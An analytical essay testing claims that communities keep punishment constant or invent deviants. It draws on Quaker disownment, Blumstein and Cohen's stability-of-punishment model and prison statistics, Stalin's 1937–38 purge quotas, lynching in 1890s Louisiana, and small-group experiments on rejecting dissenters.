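Monks and Quakers are unusual people, which limits what their discipline can show about everyone else. Benedict told abbots not to let newcomers in easily. A candidate had to wait at the door for several days, then spend a year on trial, during which the monks read him the whole Rule three times. Men who could not bear to be corrected for small faults, such as dropping a plate, presumably left. Those who stayed may have punished small faults because the monastery attracted and kept people who minded them.

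Most eighteenth-century Friends were born into the Society, but its discipline still selected who stayed. According to Macmillan, meetings allowed a couple to marry only if they had enough land and livestock to support a family. Poorer Quakers therefore married late, never married, or married without permission, for which the meeting often expelled them. The loss of these poorer members partly explains why the Society became more prosperous.

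Enforcing the Quaker marriage rule may have increased the number of offenders, even though expelling the people most likely to break rules might be expected to reduce it. Every Friend whom a meeting disowned for marrying out left fewer partners for those who stayed, and in a small meeting that would have made another marriage to an outsider more likely. Offences could therefore continue without the meeting lowering its threshold for punishment.

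Disownment could also shrink a community quickly. A meeting of 300 that disowned 2 per cent of its members a year, and otherwise neither gained nor lost anyone, would be down to about 200 after twenty years, even though the share of offenders stayed constant. In Dublin alone, Friends disowned 174 people for marrying outside the Society between 1800 and 1860. By 1858 British Friends were so few that a worried gentleman offered a prize for the best essay on the causes of their decline. Hall (1972), in *An Historical Study of the Discipline of the Society of Friends, 1758-1861*, examines how far the discipline was to blame, and ends with its major reforms in 1861. Such losses count against the usefulness claim for a group that wants to survive. A defender could say that a smaller Society was also more united, and that Friends could hardly have campaigned against slavery with slaveholders in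 their business meetings.

Exclusion is also easier when people have somewhere else to go. A disowned Quaker in Philadelphia kept his house, his trade and his vote, and could join another church. Some Friends whom the Society had disowned for supporting the American Revolution founded the Free Quakers in 1781, according to Quakers & Slavery's *Glossary*. In Massachusetts, the prominent Friend Timothy Davis lost his membership for a pamphlet that urged Quakers to pay taxes to the revolutionary government. In these cases Friends excluded a political conviction along with the people who held it, but the conviction survived outside the Society. A country that wanted to exclude an opinion in this way would have to find somewhere else for the people who held it to live.

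### Friends who stopped disowning

Quaker history also contains the best counterexample to the idea that strict communities must punish often. Before the 1750s, Pennsylvania Friends had a written discipline that covered everything from dress to business and was demanding by most people's standards. Yet they imposed far fewer sanctions than their grandchildren did, although, if Sahle is right, they behaved no better. For decades, a community resembling Durkheim's saints let many small faults go, as Tarde had expected saints to do.

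These sources call for some caution. The minutes leave out the private warnings that were supposed to come first, and early Friends may have given many of them. The visiting ministers who called the discipline ruined were also promoting a reform. But even many private warnings would not support Durkheim's stronger prediction, because warning someone privately is very different from treating a fault as a crime.

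Very few Friends are disowned today, according to Friends Historical Library of Swarthmore College. At a Quaker conference in Wichita in 1984, participants from all branches of the Society filled in a questionnaire about discipline, and none knew of a recent disownment in their own meeting. One wrote that members in their eighties could not remember any. The answers showed that members were still doing the whole range of things that had once led to disownment, so the practice had not declined for lack of offences.

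People who attend a theology conference are not a random sample, and a question about disownment would miss cold looks and awkward conversations. These Friends were also much less strict than their ancestors, so they can't show how a community of saints behaves. They are still strong evidence against a constant rate of formal punishment, since the same religious society went from few disownments to many and then almost to none. They are weaker evidence against the inevitability claim, because a meeting that never expels anyone may still show disapproval of a member who repeatedly speaks too long in worship.

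## Prison populations as a test of constant punishment

Modern states count their prisoners every year, so researchers can test the constancy claim over longer periods than Puritan court records allow. In the 1970s a group of American researchers thought the data supported a revised version of the claim. Soon afterwards, the US imprisonment rate began to climb, and by 2008 it was more than four times its old average.

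### From constant crime to constant punishment

Blumstein and Cohen (1973), in *A Theory of the Stability of Punishment*, argued that researchers should look for a constant level of punishment, however much crime people actually commit. Nobody can count all the crimes in a country, because victims fail to report many of them, drug use has no victim to report it, and the police ignore some offences they know about. Blumstein and Cohen also argued that Durkheim and Erikson meant only the acts that a community recognises and punishes. This is a fair reading of Erikson, but Durkheim never claimed that the level was constant.

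Their model places everyone in a society on a scale of conduct, *x*, which runs from the compulsively moralistic to the severely criminal. It has four parts:

- *f(x)* is the distribution of behaviour, meaning how common each level of conduct is.
- *B* is the punishment threshold.
- *C(x)* is the probability that the authorities arrest and convict someone whose conduct is at *x*.
- *g(x)* is the severity of the punishment, which rises as conduct gets worse.

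The total amount of punishment, α, is then

α = ∫ *g(x)* · *C(x)* · *f(x)* d*x*, taken over all *x* above *B*.

α is the sum, over every level of conduct beyond the threshold, of how common the conduct is multiplied by the chance of conviction and the severity of the penalty. Blumstein and Cohen hypothesize that α stays fairly constant in any one society during stable times, because the threshold, the conviction rate or the penalties change to compensate for changes in conduct.

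Suppose that conduct in a town of 10,000 people follows a normal curve, as adult heights roughly do, and that the town punishes anyone whose conduct is more than 2 standard deviations worse than average. That is 2.3 per cent of the town, or 228 people. Then everyone's conduct improves by half a standard deviation, and only 0.6 per cent, or 62 people, are still past the threshold. To punish 228 people again, the town has to lower the threshold to 1.5 standard deviations worse than the old average. The 166 people this adds are doing things that about 440 people used to do without being punished.

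Durkheim argued that a monastery of saints would treat minor faults as crimes, but he did not say how far the threshold for punishment would fall. The model makes his argument quantitative by assuming that the threshold falls exactly far enough to keep the amount of punishment constant.

The town could also keep α constant without changing its threshold. If it punished the remaining 62 offenders 3.7 times as hard, a one-year sentence would become three years and eight months, and total punishment would be the same as before. Nobody would go to prison for a minor fault, and the number of offenders would still have dropped by almost three-quarters. Punishment can therefore stay constant even if the replacement claim and Erikson's constancy claim are both false. A prison count can't distinguish more offenders from longer sentences, because sentencing a hundred people a year to one year each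 eventually fills as many cells as sentencing twenty-five a year to four years each.

### What might hold punishment steady

Blumstein and Cohen described a long series of small conflicts between police, prosecutors, judges and legislators, whose results happen to balance without any official watching α and deciding that it is too high. In the 1960s, for example, the Supreme Court under Earl Warren made it harder to convict defendants, which lowered *C(x)* while crime was rising.

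They gave two reasons why punishment should not rise too far. The first is that courts and prisons cost money, and prisoners do little productive work. The second is that a society that brands too many of its members as criminals risks turning them, and the people close to them, against it. Erikson's argument about courts and cells does not include the second reason, which is more interesting because it would apply even in a country that could afford any number of prisons.

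They expected that officials with too little work would keep punishment from falling too far. Federal money had recently enlarged the criminal justice system, and they thought it unlikely that the system would let itself "become bored from inactivity". In a later paper, they and a third author added that a society which punishes too few people fails to reinforce its basic values and becomes unstable. Here the usefulness claim is used to explain why punishment recovers after a fall. That explanation would need its own evidence, since a country could suffer from too little punishment without anyone noticing the cause or acting on it.

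Another part of the 1973 paper fits badly with Durkheim's society of saints. Blumstein and Cohen assumed that people press harder for someone's punishment the further his conduct is from their own. They therefore expected uniform societies to punish less than varied ones, and used this to explain why Norway imprisoned fewer people than the United States. If they were right, a monastery full of very similar people should feel little pressure to punish anyone. Durkheim thought its members would be as scandalised as people elsewhere, so he must have expected smaller differences to provoke just as strong a reaction.

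### Three fairly steady series

The evidence was a count of prisoners in two countries. Blumstein, Cohen and Nagin added a count for Canada in *The Dynamics of a Homeostatic Punishment Process* (1977).

| Country | Years | Average prisoners per 100,000 | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1930–70 | 110.2 | 8.9 | 8% |
| Norway | 1880–1964 | 52.5 | 8.2 | 16% |
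| Canada | 1880–1959 | 42.5 | 6.1 | 14% |

The averages are not strictly comparable. The Canadian rate is per 100,000 people aged 16 or over. The American and Canadian figures also mostly cover people serving at least a year, while a typical Norwegian sentence rarely exceeded two months. The test of the hypothesis is how much each country's rate varied around its own average.

The American series is the most impressive because the population grew by two-thirds over those forty years, but the rate was less steady than the standard deviation suggests. It fell from 131.5 in 1940 to 95.5 by 1945. Blumstein and Cohen attributed the drop to the Second World War, when the armed forces took many men who might otherwise have been in prison. They were less sure about the earlier peak, which they suggested might be an after-effect of the Depression, a precursor of the war, or an artefact of smoothing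 the figures. Leaving out 1938–45 reduced the standard deviation to 5.9, but almost any series will look steadier without its most unusual years.

The starting date also makes the rate look more stable. Official figures go back five years further, to 1925, when the rate was only 79, and it had risen by about 40 per cent by 1931.

The last ten years also fit the hypothesis poorly. The imprisonment rate fell from 120.8 in 1961 to 96.7 in 1970, while reported crime per head rose by 144 per cent between 1960 and 1970. Some of that increase came from better reporting and from inflation, which pushed more thefts over the $50 threshold for the national index, but Blumstein and Cohen accepted that crime had really risen. Under their hypothesis, more lenient treatment should have cancelled out the rise in crime and left imprisonment flat, but it fell by a fifth.

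A shortage of cells can't explain this fall. The number of prisoners dropped from about 220,000 to 196,000 along with the rate, and Blumstein and Cohen found considerable evidence that American prisons were far from full. The fall also counts against Erikson's argument about capacity, since officials in the 1960s left cells empty even though there was plenty of ordinary crime to fill them.

### Which offences the police let go

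Blumstein and Cohen also looked for signs of the threshold moving. If serious crime rises, they reasoned, officials can hardly stop punishing murder and robbery, so they should relax over offences without victims. (The American senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan took up this side of the argument twenty years later.)

Arrests for the main violent crimes rose by 83 per cent between 1960 and 1970, and for the main property crimes by 87 per cent. Blumstein and Cohen listed seven categories of offence, out of 29, in which arrests had decreased. Arrests for gambling fell by 38 per cent, for vagrancy by 41 per cent and for drunkenness by 14 per cent. Arrests also fell for sex offences other than rape and prostitution, for offences against the family and on mere suspicion. Arrests for the seventh, disorderly conduct, fell only in the second half of the decade and rose slightly over the whole period.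 Apart from the family offences, which were mostly matters like desertion and unpaid support, these are the victimless offences that Blumstein and Cohen expected officials to treat more leniently.

But prostitution arrests rose by 58 per cent, arrests under the liquor laws by 59 per cent and drug arrests by 741 per cent. Blumstein and Cohen explained the rise in drug arrests by arguing that drug use had spread faster than the law could adjust. They thought the adjustment had begun in 1970, when Congress reduced possession of marijuana for personal use from a felony to a misdemeanour. They read a 359 per cent rise in arrests for handling stolen goods as leniency too, on the theory that police were charging burglars with a lesser offence.

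Both explanations are possible, but together they make the hypothesis very hard to refute. A supporter can interpret a fall in arrests as a sign that the threshold has moved, and a rise as a sign either that it is about to move or that officials are using milder charges. Some of the decreases may also have simpler causes. A police force with many more robberies to deal with will have less time for vagrants, even if total punishment has no normal level.

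The paper ended with predictions for the 1970s, which are a better test because the authors could not fit them to the figures. If crime fell, they expected harsher sentences and new offences, perhaps for ecological nuisances. If it kept rising, they expected growing pressure to decriminalise victimless offences.

### Modelling the flow through prison

The three authors of the 1977 paper wanted to know what sort of process could produce such series. They found that in all three countries they could predict a year's imprisonment rate fairly well from the rates of the two years before. For the United States the equation was:

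this year's rate = 22.74 + 1.42 × last year's rate − 0.63 × the rate of the year before

If the rate has been 120 for two years in a row, the equation gives 117.5 for the next year, which is closer to the average. If the rate has just risen from 110 to 120, the equation gives about 124, so the rate keeps rising for a while before it falls. The rate therefore moves in waves around a resting level of about 108. The waves last about 11 years in the United States, 16 in Canada and 25 in Norway.

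Blumstein and colleagues then tried to build a model of people's movements that would generate waves like these. Their first version divided the population into prisoners, ex-prisoners and people who had never been to prison. With realistic Canadian figures it produced no waves, so they rejected it.

The second version divided the population into law-abiding people, active criminals and prisoners. Each year some law-abiding people turn to crime, some criminals give it up, some go to prison, and some prisoners are released, a third of them straight back into crime. The numbers of Canadians entering and leaving prison were known, but the number of criminals and the length of a criminal career had to be guessed. With plausible guesses, the model gave coefficients of 1.31 to 1.42 for the imprisonment rate one year earlier and −0.43 to −0.50 for the rate two years earlier. The actual Canadian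 data for 1925–60 gave 1.23 and −0.43. This is a good match for such a rough model, although the model's constant term was at most about half the real one.

The match gives little support to the hypothesis, however, because the authors had to hold all the rates of movement fixed to make the mathematics manageable. The boundary between criminals and law-abiding people therefore never moved in response to the number of prisoners. They acknowledged that this left out a central element of their theory and presented the model as a first step. In the model, the prison population settles down after a rise because more prisoners mean more releases. If a model without any adjustment of standards can roughly reproduce the Canadian waves, the waves are not evidence that Canadians adjusted their standards.

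In the same model, policy could easily change the level at which the prison population settles. Shortening the average time in prison from five years to one reduced the number of prisoners from 176 to 35 per 100,000, while the number of criminals hardly changed. According to the theory, public and official pressure would bring the prison population back to its old level, but the equations leave out that pressure and contain nothing else that would have this effect.

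### Why a flat line proves little

A bakery may sell about a hundred loaves every day because the baker aims for a hundred, or because the same hundred customers keep coming. An observer can tell which only when conditions change, such as when a new housing estate opens next door.

Imprisonment rates, too, may stay level because some pressure restores them, because their causes haven't changed much, or because one cause happens to offset another. They also move slowly, since most of the people in prison this year were there last year. The recovery after 1945 doesn't by itself show a pressure toward a normal level, because the men who had left for the war also came home, which ended the disturbance.

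Even a series with no normal level can stay close to its average for decades. The American rate typically moved by four or five points from one year to the next. If each year's move had been random, with nothing to pull the rate back, about two in five forty-year series would have varied as little as the real one did. That calculation somewhat understates the evidence for Blumstein and Cohen's view, because the real rises and falls tended to continue for several years, and a random series that did the same would stray further. With this taken into account, fewer than one in ten would have varied so little. The American figures are therefore some evidence, but not strong evidence, that something pulled the rate back towards a level, and they don't show what it was.

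David Rauma challenged the hypothesis in the *Journal of Criminal Law and Criminology* in 1981, and Blumstein and three colleagues published a reply on how to test it. Berk, Rauma, Messinger and colleagues tested it more directly in *Test of the Stability of Punishment Hypothesis* (1981), using models from macroeconomics that explicitly represent a tendency towards equilibrium. Such models can show whether the gap between the actual rate and its supposed normal level helps to predict the next change. If a high rate is no more likely to fall than a low one, the rate has no tendency to return to that level. Berk and colleagues applied their models to California from 1851, when its prison system opened, to 1970, and found no evidence for the hypothesis.

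Defenders could object that prison is only one form of punishment, so a fall in imprisonment might hide a rise in another. Berk, Rauma and Messinger (1982), in *Further Test of the Stability of Punishment Hypothesis*, partly met this objection by measuring spending, which can combine different kinds of penalty in a single figure. They compared California's spending on corrections with its spending on other public services from 1860 to 1970, and the results did not support the hypothesis either.

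California is a hard case for any theory of stable punishment because its population grew to about 20 million between the gold rush and the end of the period studied. Blumstein and Cohen had limited their hypothesis to relatively stable times. But they had also cited as support the fact that the American imprisonment rate stayed level while the population grew quickly, so rapid growth can't also excuse California's unsteady rate.

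### The United States after 1970

The dispute soon mattered less, because the American rate left its old range altogether.

| Year | State and federal prisoners per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 1930 | 104 |
| 1940 | 132 |
| 1961 | 121 |
| 1970 | 97 |
| 2008 | 504 |
| 2013 | 479 |
| 2021 | 350 |
| 2022 | 355 |
| 2023 | 360 |

The 2008 figure is 44 standard deviations above the average, with both measures taken from the earlier series. The later series counts only prisoners with sentences of more than a year, but no change of definition could account for a difference this large.

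Reported crime kept rising in the 1970s, so Blumstein and Cohen's second prediction applied. They expected leniency, and several states reduced penalties for marijuana, but the general response was harsher punishment. According to UW–Madison News' *Incarceration rates are declining* (2026), the number of prisoners grew from about 300,000 at the end of the 1970s to just over 1.5 million in 2009, largely because of more severe policing and sentencing. In the model's terms, *C(x)* and *g(x)* rose instead of falling.

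Imprisonment has since fallen. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Prisoners in 2023* (2025) puts the rate at the end of 2023 at 360, 25 per cent lower than ten years earlier. Part of the fall came in 2020, when courts closed and prisons released people because of the pandemic. The rate was lowest at the end of 2021, at 350, according to official figures in NCJA's *In Reversal of Trend, Prison Populations Grew 2% Last Year* (2023). The Sentencing Project's *Mass Incarceration Trends* (2026) reports that the number of prisoners then rose by 2 per cent in 2022 and again in 2023, when it rose in 39 states. Federal prisons hold about an eighth of all prisoners, and their numbers fell by about 1 per cent in 2024, according to *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025* (Snell, 2026).

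The three annual figures between 350 and 360 are far too few to show a new normal level, and a rate that can settle at any level has no normal level in any useful sense. Even at its recent low point, the rate was more than three times the average for 1930–70.

### Empty cells in the Netherlands

The Dutch imprisonment rate changed just as much in proportion, and in both directions. In the early 1970s it was around 20 per 100,000, one of the lowest in Europe. By the mid-2000s it had risen to about 125, and ten years later it had halved to about 60.

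This left the Dutch government with more prisons than it needed. It closed some and rented out others, one to Belgium from 2010 and one to Norway from 2015, to hold those countries' prisoners. Erikson would have expected Dutch courts to fill the spare prisons. The rented cells were filled with people convicted under other countries' laws, so Dutch standards didn't have to change.

Norway is the best remaining case for a constant imprisonment rate. In the early 2020s its rate was between 50 and 60 per 100,000 people, close to its average for 1880–1964, although it had been above 70 a few years earlier. But if only one of several countries has stayed near its old level, chance may be enough to explain it.

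### What defenders can still say

One possible defence is that prisons took over from other institutions. Erikson counted hospital beds along with cells, and American public mental hospitals held about 560,000 patients in 1955, roughly 340 for every 100,000 people. With prisoners included, the rate was about 450. In 2008, when the hospitals were almost empty, the combined rate was about 520, surprisingly close to the 1955 figure. But the hospitals emptied long before the prisons filled, so by 1980 the combined rate was only about 200. Many of the patients had also been elderly, so it is unlikely that the same sort of people simply moved from one institution to the other.

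The recent fall in imprisonment doesn't seem to be the result of a shift to milder penalties. According to official figures quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *People Under the Supervision of Adult Correctional Systems in the US*, the rate of people on probation or parole also fell, from 1,950 per 100,000 adults in 2013 to 1,430 in 2023.

A better defence is that punishment stays constant only where officials are free to adjust it. For much of the twentieth century, American judges chose sentences from a wide range and parole boards decided when to release people, so officials could quietly let more prisoners out when numbers rose. Legislators then took away much of this discretion. California passed a law in 1976 that fixed most prison terms in advance. By 1994, when its voters approved life sentences for many third offences, its incarceration rate had risen by more than 400 per cent. The loss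 of discretion may well explain why the American rate was steady before the 1970s and not afterwards. But on this account constancy depends on particular institutions, which a legislature can abolish, whereas Erikson had suggested it might hold for communities in general.

It would also explain why countries differ so much. *States of Incarceration* (Widra 2024) reports that every American state, including New York and Massachusetts, locks up a larger share of its people than most nations. Blumstein and Cohen expected a varied society like the United States to have a higher rate than Norway, but American society did not become five times as varied between 1970 and 2008, when its incarceration rate rose about fivefold.

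The fall in American crime is a separate test of the replacement claim, because serious offences became much rarer. Reported property crime fell by 41 per cent between 2005 and 2019, and violent crime by 32 per cent between 2000 and 2019. In a study described by UW–Madison News, the sociologists Michael Light and Jason Robey compared these falls with the numbers of arrests and prison sentences. They found that the decline in crime accounted for essentially all of the drop in prison admissions for violent and property offences. The chance that such a crime led to an arrest barely changed, and the chance that an arrest led to prison rose only a little.

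That small rise is in the direction the replacement claim predicts, and so is an apparent increase in time served. Admissions to prison fell by a third after 2007, but the imprisonment rate in state prisons fell by only a fifth, which suggests that the people who did go to prison stayed longer. Neither change came close to making up for the missing offenders.

With fewer robbers and burglars to deal with, officials could have imprisoned more drug users. Surveys show that illicit drug use increased, yet admissions to prison for drug crimes fell by 46 per cent. A defender of the constant punishment claim could reply that new offences are at first met with fines, dismissals and public shaming, which a prison count would miss. This is a fair point about Durkheim's saints, whose faults would put few of them in jail. But it also means that imprisonment rates can't be evidence that those faults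 have become crimes.

These series are nearly irrelevant to the claim that every community finds someone to exclude. No country in them stopped imprisoning people, but they all still had murderers and thieves, so none resembled a community without serious offenders.

Prison figures can't establish the usefulness claim either, but they make one version of it less plausible. Blumstein and colleagues thought that a society that punished too few people would become unstable until it punished more. The Dutch prison population halved in the ten years to the mid-2010s, and no obvious breakdown in respect for the law followed. Perhaps the remaining 60 prisoners per 100,000 people are enough to remind everyone that theft is wrong. If so, that rate would presumably be enough in the United States too, and most American prisoners would not be needed for that purpose.

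## Whether threatened groups punish more: a purge, lynchings and an experiment

The prison figures cover ordinary decades, but Erikson also predicted that communities would punish more during a boundary crisis. The Massachusetts persecutions were not a fair test of this, because he had inferred some of the crises from the persecutions. In the 1970s three American sociologists tested the prediction on other cases. Walter Connor studied Stalin's purges, James Inverarity studied lynching in Louisiana, and Pat Lauderdale studied discussion groups in a laboratory.

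### Stalin's quotas

Connor (1972), in *The Manufacture of Deviance*, used the Soviet purge of 1936–38 to test generalisations that earlier writers had drawn from witch-hunts. He concluded that the amount of deviance a society recognises need not stay constant, because a state can increase it "radically and swiftly". He thought this required a special, repressive system of control, and that the increase could go further if the state seemed to have a cheap way of isolating people, as the Soviet Union did in its labour camps.

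Official Soviet figures that came to light later support him. Courts and secret-police tribunals passed about 1,100 death sentences for political crimes in 1936, 353,000 in 1937, 329,000 in 1938 and 2,600 in 1939. In *The Social Origins of Terror and Repression in the Soviet Union*, Goldman (2015) puts the number of people convicted of such crimes in 1937 and 1938 at more than 1.3 million. Punishment therefore rose enormously, along with alarm.

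Connor wrote before historians could read the secret orders behind these figures. Nikolai Ezhov, the head of the political police (the NKVD), began the largest operation by issuing Order No. 00447 on 30 July 1937. It targeted former kulaks (peasants whom the state had dispossessed as too rich), criminals and other "anti-Soviet elements". The translated extract *Mass Repressions* (Ezhov 1937) shows that he divided them into a first category to be shot and a second to be sent to a camp or prison for eight to ten years. Each region had a quota for both categories. Tribunals of three, usually the local NKVD chief, the party secretary and the prosecutor, decided the cases without a normal trial.

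*The Great Terror*, a chapter of Marc Jansen and Nikita Petrov's 2002 biography of Ezhov, traces what happened to the quotas. The Dmitriev Affair's *The Great Terror, 1937-1938* gives a newer, higher count.

| Order No. 00447 | Death | Camp or prison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original quotas, July 1937 | 75,950 | 193,000 | 268,950 |
| Sentences by November 1938, from Jansen and Petrov | 386,798 | 380,599 | 767,397 |
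| The same, from The Dmitriev Affair | 443,220 | 388,672 | 831,892 |

In another chapter, *The Great Terror*, Gregory calculates that even the original quotas required 883 executions every working day for four months. He also writes that the NKVD shot 681,000 people under this order, but that figure is roughly the total for all political executions in the two years. It includes separate operations against Poles, Germans and other minorities, which had no quotas and led to 247,157 death sentences.

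The quota Erikson had in mind depended on existing courts and cells, whereas Soviet leaders decided on the number of convicts first and then paid for the capacity. On 31 July the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, set aside 75 million roubles for the operation, a third of it for rail fares to the camps, and advanced a further 10 million for organising camps. Shooting people required no cells, which may help explain why death sentences reached five times their original quota while other sentences reached only twice theirs.

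### A ruler's choice

The regions influenced their own quotas. In early July Stalin asked them for estimates, and Nikita Khrushchev, then the Moscow party leader, reported 41,305 suitable people in his province. Ezhov's order allowed for 35,000. After the operation started, regional chiefs kept asking for more. Omsk began with a quota of 1,000 executions, and by December its tribunal had condemned 11,050 people to death. Michael Ellman studied these exchanges in *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD Order 00447* (2010) and concluded that the regions' role was significant but subordinate.

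The Omsk chief's behaviour fits that description. By December Moscow had raised his limit, and he wrote to ask for approval of the 50 death sentences, out of 11,000, that still exceeded it. Since he needed permission even for those 50, he was not acting on local indignation. Jansen and Petrov found that most regions kept strictly to their quotas, including the increases.

It is harder to tell whether the regional chiefs were eager or afraid. One later said that Ezhov had threatened the slower chiefs at a conference in July 1937, and the NKVD did arrest several regional chiefs that month. Another said that the chiefs had tried to outdo each other with gigantic numbers. Both men testified as prisoners, and each had reason to shift the blame. But whether the chiefs were eager or afraid, they were responding to what Moscow wanted.

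Stalin himself felt threatened. Jansen and Petrov argue that he expected a war and wanted to destroy any potential "fifth column" before it came. His choice of victims supports this, since most of the minorities he singled out had ties to hostile neighbouring states. After Japan invaded North China in 1937, his government deported 171,781 Koreans from the Soviet Far East to Central Asia. Goldman adds that each wave of arrests produced new confessions, which made the leaders more suspicious still. These confrontations with supposed enemies seem to have made the leaders more frightened rather than settling any uncertainty.

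But fear of war doesn't explain why the killing stopped. Stalin ended the mass operations and dismissed Ezhov in November 1938. Death sentences fell by 99 per cent in 1939, the year war broke out in Europe. If the outside threat had been enough to drive the purge, the purge should have continued or got worse.

Secrecy is another difficulty for Erikson, because boundary maintenance needs an audience. The show trials of former party leaders had one, but the mass operations, which killed far more people, were a state secret. The NKVD chief in Western Siberia told his officers that if they buried bodies in a wood, they should cut the turf first and put it back over the graves. People must have noticed that their neighbours had vanished, but they could not easily learn from this what conduct to avoid.

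Much of the purge punished people for belonging to a suspect class, not for deviant conduct. As Gregory points out, Ezhov's categories defined people as enemies by who they were, and a former kulak who had served his sentence could still be shot. Most of the categories did mention continuing anti-Soviet activity, but Ezhov told his regional chiefs that an extra thousand deaths would be "not such a big deal".

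As Connor argued, the purge is strong evidence against the claim that the share of offenders stays constant. It is weaker evidence that communities in crisis look for deviants. It shows that a frightened dictator can order a persecution and that thousands of officials may compete to carry it out. Nobody knows how many people ordinary Soviet citizens would have chosen to punish that year.

### Lynching and the Populists

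Lynching comes closer to punishment by a community. Inverarity (1976), in *Populism and Lynching in Louisiana, 1889-1896*, chose it because large crowds took part openly and election results provided a separate measure of the crisis. He also wanted to avoid a weakness in Erikson's work. Erikson had told him that he picked his three Puritan episodes because historians almost unanimously considered them critical, and no one could apply that rule elsewhere.

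After the federal occupation that followed the Civil War, most white Southerners, whatever their class, supported the Democrats. They feared that a split among white voters would give black voters the balance of power. In the 1890s the Populists, a party of small farmers and labourers, broke this unity. They sought black votes, arguing that poor farmers had the same interests whatever their colour, and allied with the Republicans. In 1896 they and other opponents of the Democrats won 40 per cent of the seats in Louisiana's assembly. Inverarity treated this as a boundary crisis for the state's whites.

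His data came from a list of lynchings that the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People had compiled from newspapers. It contained 95 incidents in Louisiana between 1889 and 1896, and he could assign 83 of them to one of the state's 59 parishes (its counties). Each incident counted once, however many people died, and the worst had eleven victims. Most victims were black, but in 14 cases they were white.

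Inverarity reported an average of 13 incidents a year from 1892 to 1896, when the Populists were strongest, and 17 in the three election years. Together with his totals, these averages imply the following pattern:

| Years | Lynching incidents a year |
|---|---|
| 1889–91 | about 10 |
| 1892, 1894 and 1896 (elections) | 17 |
| 1893 and 1895 | about 7 |
| 1897–1918 | 5 |

The figures are uncertain, because a footnote in the same paper gives only 43 victims for the three election years, fewer than the 51 incidents the average implies. If the figures are roughly right, lynchings rose in election years but were no more common between elections than before the Populists organised. This seems to count against explaining the rise by a crisis of confidence among whites, since such a crisis would presumably have lasted from one election to the next.

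The peaks might mean that whites used lynching to frighten black voters. Inverarity doubted this because mobs accused 79 per cent of their victims of murder or rape in election years and only 46 per cent in other years. He would have expected more victims accused of no crime if the aim had been political. He also found that open political murder was so common that the killers hardly needed a pretext. But a lynching can terrify black voters even if the victim took no interest in politics and the mob believed the accusation.

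### Comparing the parishes

In his main test, Inverarity compared parishes. Durkheim used the term mechanical solidarity for the unity of people who are alike and share the same values, and he expected such people to punish offences with passion. Nobody can observe solidarity directly, so Inverarity estimated it with a statistical model. He assumed whites would be more united where more of the inhabitants were black, where the parish was rural, and where most people belonged to the same branch of Christianity. He also assumed this unity would show in the Democratic share of the vote in 1892 and 1896.

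The model fitted the data acceptably, and parishes with more solidarity had more lynchings. Almost all the differences in estimated solidarity came from the black share of the population. Religion mattered little, and parishes with towns were slightly more united than rural ones, the opposite of what he expected.

He then tried a simpler explanation, that mobs lynched more black people where more black people lived. The number of black inhabitants had a correlation of 0.42 with the number of lynchings, higher than that of any of his indicators of solidarity. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) The Democratic vote had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.21. When he added the size of the black population to the model, the estimated effect of solidarity fell by more than half, but he still thought the remaining effect supported Erikson.

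Richard Bagozzi, Ira Wasserman, and Whitney Pope and Charles Ragin published three critical comments in the same journal in 1977, and Inverarity replied to them. Pope and Ragin questioned whether Durkheim's concepts fitted the case. This is a serious objection because mechanical solidarity was supposed to unite a whole society, and in the average Louisiana parish half the inhabitants were black. Inverarity used the term "solidarity" for the unity of white residents against black residents.

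The Democratic vote is also a poor measure of white unity. Inverarity acknowledged that planters could coerce black voters and that Democratic officials could falsify the count. In the bitter 1896 election for governor, the Democratic vote was higher in parishes with more black inhabitants, with a correlation of about 0.65. In the presidential election later that year, which contemporaries considered fair, the correlation was −0.10. It changed partly because the Populists were by then backing the Democratic candidate, but the earlier figure probably reflects fraud as much as white unity.

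Even if the measure were sound, the result would fit Erikson's theory poorly. The crisis was a loss of white unity, so one would expect the most lynchings where the Populists had done the most to destroy that unity. Inverarity found more lynchings where unity was greatest. He concluded that a crisis leads to persecution only to the extent that a community is already united. This is possible, since whites who had joined the Populists may have had less unity to defend, but the theory would then apply only to communities divided enough to be in crisis and still united enough to punish.

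Inverarity also counted every lynching as one incident, whether a few men hanged a suspected thief at night or a crowd posed for photographs. The second kind has more to do with Durkheim's theory. Smångs (2016), in *Modernization and Lynching in the New South*, separated lynchings in Georgia and Louisiana between 1882 and 1930 by how far the local community took part, supported the killing and made a ceremony of it.

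In a later article on lynching, Garland argued that a public lynching "produced the very values it claimed to celebrate and display", rather than reaffirming what everyone already believed. If so, the usefulness claim is partly right about lynchings, because they may well have bound whites together. But whites were only part of the community, and any unity they gained came from terrorising their neighbours.

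Lynching became rarer after 1896, although racial hatred grew. Inverarity took this as a sign that lynching had depended on the split among whites and not on hatred alone. But the Democrats had reunited whites partly by taking the vote from black citizens. The number of black registered voters in Louisiana fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. Whites felt more secure and killed fewer people, so a count of punishments would show an improvement, even though the state now excluded almost all of its black citizens from politics.

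### Threatened groups in the laboratory

An experiment can avoid some of these difficulties, because the researcher decides which groups face a threat. Lauderdale built on a well-known 1951 study by the social psychologist Stanley Schachter. Schachter had student clubs discuss what should happen to a young delinquent, and planted a member who disagreed with everyone else throughout. Afterwards the others ranked him low when considering whom to keep in the club, and tended to give him the dullest committee work.

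A 2014 repeat of the study partly reproduced the basic result, according to FORRT's *Deviation, rejection, and communication*, an entry in a database of replications. The members again voted against the dissenter, though the effect was smaller. They did not give him worse committee work.

In Lauderdale's experiment, published in 1976 as *Deviance and Moral Boundaries*, groups also discussed a case of delinquency with a planted dissenter, but some learned that an outside authority might not let them continue. The threatened groups rejected the dissenter more strongly. Since the dissenters followed the same instructions in every group, their behaviour could not account for the difference. This supports Erikson's view that a person can come to seem more deviant without doing anything new.

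The experiment is the cleanest of the three tests, but also the furthest from a real persecution. The members barely knew each other, and a rejected student lost almost nothing. Lauderdale also threatened the groups' survival rather than making them unsure what they stood for. Because he supplied the dissenter, the experiment can't show that a threatened group without one would have looked for someone to reject.

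Later experiments suggest that a threat can also turn people against outsiders. In *Disease Salience Effects on Desire for Affiliation With In-Group and Out-Group Members* (2020), white Americans who had been thinking about disease wanted to avoid black Americans more than white ones, while those who had been thinking about a different threat did not. The effect was small, explaining about 2 per cent of the variation in their answers, and only just reached statistical significance. The result resembles the Louisiana case more than the Boston one, because the people whom the participants avoided had nothing to do with the danger.

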